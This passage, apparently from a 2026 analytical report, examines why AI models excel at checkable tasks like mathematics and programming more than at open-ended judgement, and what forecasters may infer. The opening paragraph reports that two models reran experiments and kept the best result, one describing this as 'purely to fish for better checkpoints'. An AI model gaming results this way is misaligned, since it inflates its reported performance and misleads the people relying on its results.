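One reason a score helped so little is that it was slow to obtain and noisy. Each test of an idea took a training run, and two runs of the same method give different results. If a model runs a useless method ten times and keeps the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Both models did something like this, and Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeated attempts don't help in the same way with Lean, which rejects a false theorem however many times it is submitted.

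A second reason is that carrying out the ideas was also difficult. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. A long series of experiments is sequential work when each one depends on interpreting the last, even if the final result can be scored.

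The baseline was also demanding, because the researchers compared each model with a published success, presumably the best of many attempts by many research teams. Groups usually fail to meet this strong standard. A typical machine-learning researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have reached 15% either, so the test shows that the models were far behind the best human work, but not that they were behind most researchers. The test also covers only one invention.

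The table should probably read "cheaply, quickly and reliably checkable" in its first two rows. The Epoch AI result would then fit, but the profile would be harder to refute, since almost any failure could be blamed on a check that was slightly too slow or noisy. Someone using the profile would need to judge how good the check is before seeing how AI does.

The other misfit goes in the opposite direction. The evaluation organisation METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the models complete it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.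 The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Steady progress on such tasks refutes any claim that AI can improve only where there is something to check against. It fits more easily with a small lead, because a model can improve quickly and still trail the best people. The progress also came from newer models, whereas the argument for a small lead in that row concerns extra attempts by the same thinker. Many tasks that are hard to score as a whole also have parts that can be checked, such as any code or sums in a research report.

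When Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, they fell short of the standard it sets for staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% by that standard on jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that in a later round none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. This fits the row on open-ended judgement, though the tasks also required models to gather context and use tools, so poor taste may not be the main reason they lost marks.

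### Other explanations of uneven ability

Even where the profile fits, the pattern in human groups may have little to do with it. The main rival explanation is the one about grading from the start of the report, which the AI researcher Jason Wei named the "verifier's law" in 2025. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have an objectively right answer and a check that is fast, can run on many attempts at once, and tracks quality closely. It also helps if the check can rank attempts, since a model learns little from a string of plain failures.

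The verifier's law predicts most of what the table predicts. It also explains the Epoch AI result, where the check was slow and noisy, and it explains the two proofs better than the evidence from groups does. Groups and teams of agents gain far more on divisible tasks than on sequential ones, but a developer can grade either kind, so the law gives no reason to expect AI to do worse on long chains of reasoning.

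But a check can help both during training, when a model makes many attempts and learns from those that pass, and during use, when it can make many attempts and return one that passes. The verifier's law bears on the effect during training, and evidence from groups bears on the effect during use. In the earlier example, the same six people did very well if one of them could convince the rest and very badly if the majority decided, so their training can't explain the difference.

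Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model a kind of problem its developers had never trained it on, with and without a checker. If the checker made a large difference, that would support the argument from groups. If the model did badly even with a checker, the grading explanation would look stronger. This test would be hard for outsiders to run, as would the one Epoch AI proposed for a "deep" general ability.

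Abundant training data might also explain why models are good at programming and mathematics, since the internet holds a great deal of both. Some of the year's evidence supports this. The best score in Epoch AI's test came from GPT-6 Astra, which had evidently memorised details of the human technique. But the internet also holds an enormous number of essays, reviews and novels, so if data alone were the explanation, we would expect AI to have a clear lead in writing and criticism too. Its lead over good writers and critics is much less obvious than its lead in programming. The internet lacks a record of which research proposals turned out well, so the useful kind of data may be scarce in the same areas where nobody can check the answers.

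Finally, the unevenness may partly reflect how capabilities are measured. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models on them. Models may have large leads on other tasks without anyone being able to demonstrate them.

The *TASTE* figures show how this could happen. Suppose the experts who supplied the labels and the people who took the test were each right with probability a, and made independent mistakes. They would agree when both were right or both were wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². This equals 77% when a is about 87%. A perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time, so the test could show a lead over people of at most ten points. By the same reasoning, the best model was right about 64% of the time, so random errors in the labels can't be hiding a lead over people.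 Errors that the experts share could hide one, because a judge who avoided a fashionable mistake would be marked wrong each time.

Of these explanations, graded training is probably the largest single reason for AI's uneven abilities in 2026. It matches how companies say they build their models, and it accounts for the two proofs, which would have seemed harder based on the evidence from groups. It is unclear how much the other explanations contribute, because mathematics and programming have easy checks, plentiful data and good benchmarks all at once.

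### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have measured how much human groups and AI each gain from added capacity on the same set of tasks. The closest studies each borrow a single task from research on people. Riedl used a number-guessing game, and He and colleagues used hidden profiles. Both found that groups of AI agents lose performance in some of the ways that groups of people do, but a single task can't show whether the two kinds of group gain most on the same kinds of task.

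The 20 tasks that Hu and colleagues used would be a good starting point. Researchers could run one, three and six copies of a model on each task, then give the same model more time to think, then test a stronger model, and compare each set of gains with those of the human groups. If ranking the tasks by gain gave a similar order for human groups and extra copies, but not for the stronger model, the argument from groups would hold only for the kind of capacity that groups supply. With 20 tasks, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.45 to stand out from chance, so a weak relationship would be easy to miss.

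### What a forecaster may infer

The safest inference is that AI's lead will stay larger on work that can be checked easily, quickly and reliably than on work that can't. About 90% confidence in this seems reasonable for the next few years. Most of that confidence comes from AI's own record, however, so someone who knew no group psychology could hold the same view.

Evidence from groups helps more with a narrower forecast. If two tasks are equally checkable, AI performance should improve faster on the more divisible one as developers pay for more copies of the same model. The probability of this is perhaps about 75%, since experiments on agents support it but mostly used weaker models.

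A forecast that AI will remain near human level in taste deserves much less confidence. The flat scores on *TASTE* support it, but METR's finding of progress on hard-to-score tasks counts against it. The failure of committees is weak evidence here, for the reasons given earlier. Anyone who claims to know how this will look in five years probably has less than an even chance of being right.

The profile is almost no help in predicting dates. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in about 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Some had probably not updated their numbers, but few can have expected a proof in 2026. Claude itself, asked about a 40-day period, put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who knew only that a proof could be checked could have predicted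 that mathematicians would accept one quickly, but not when it would appear.

Afterwards traders may have overcorrected. The market price of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low and that the new price was an overreaction. A solution to P versus NP was as easy to check before the Riemann proof as after it, so the traders must have changed their minds about how good the models are.
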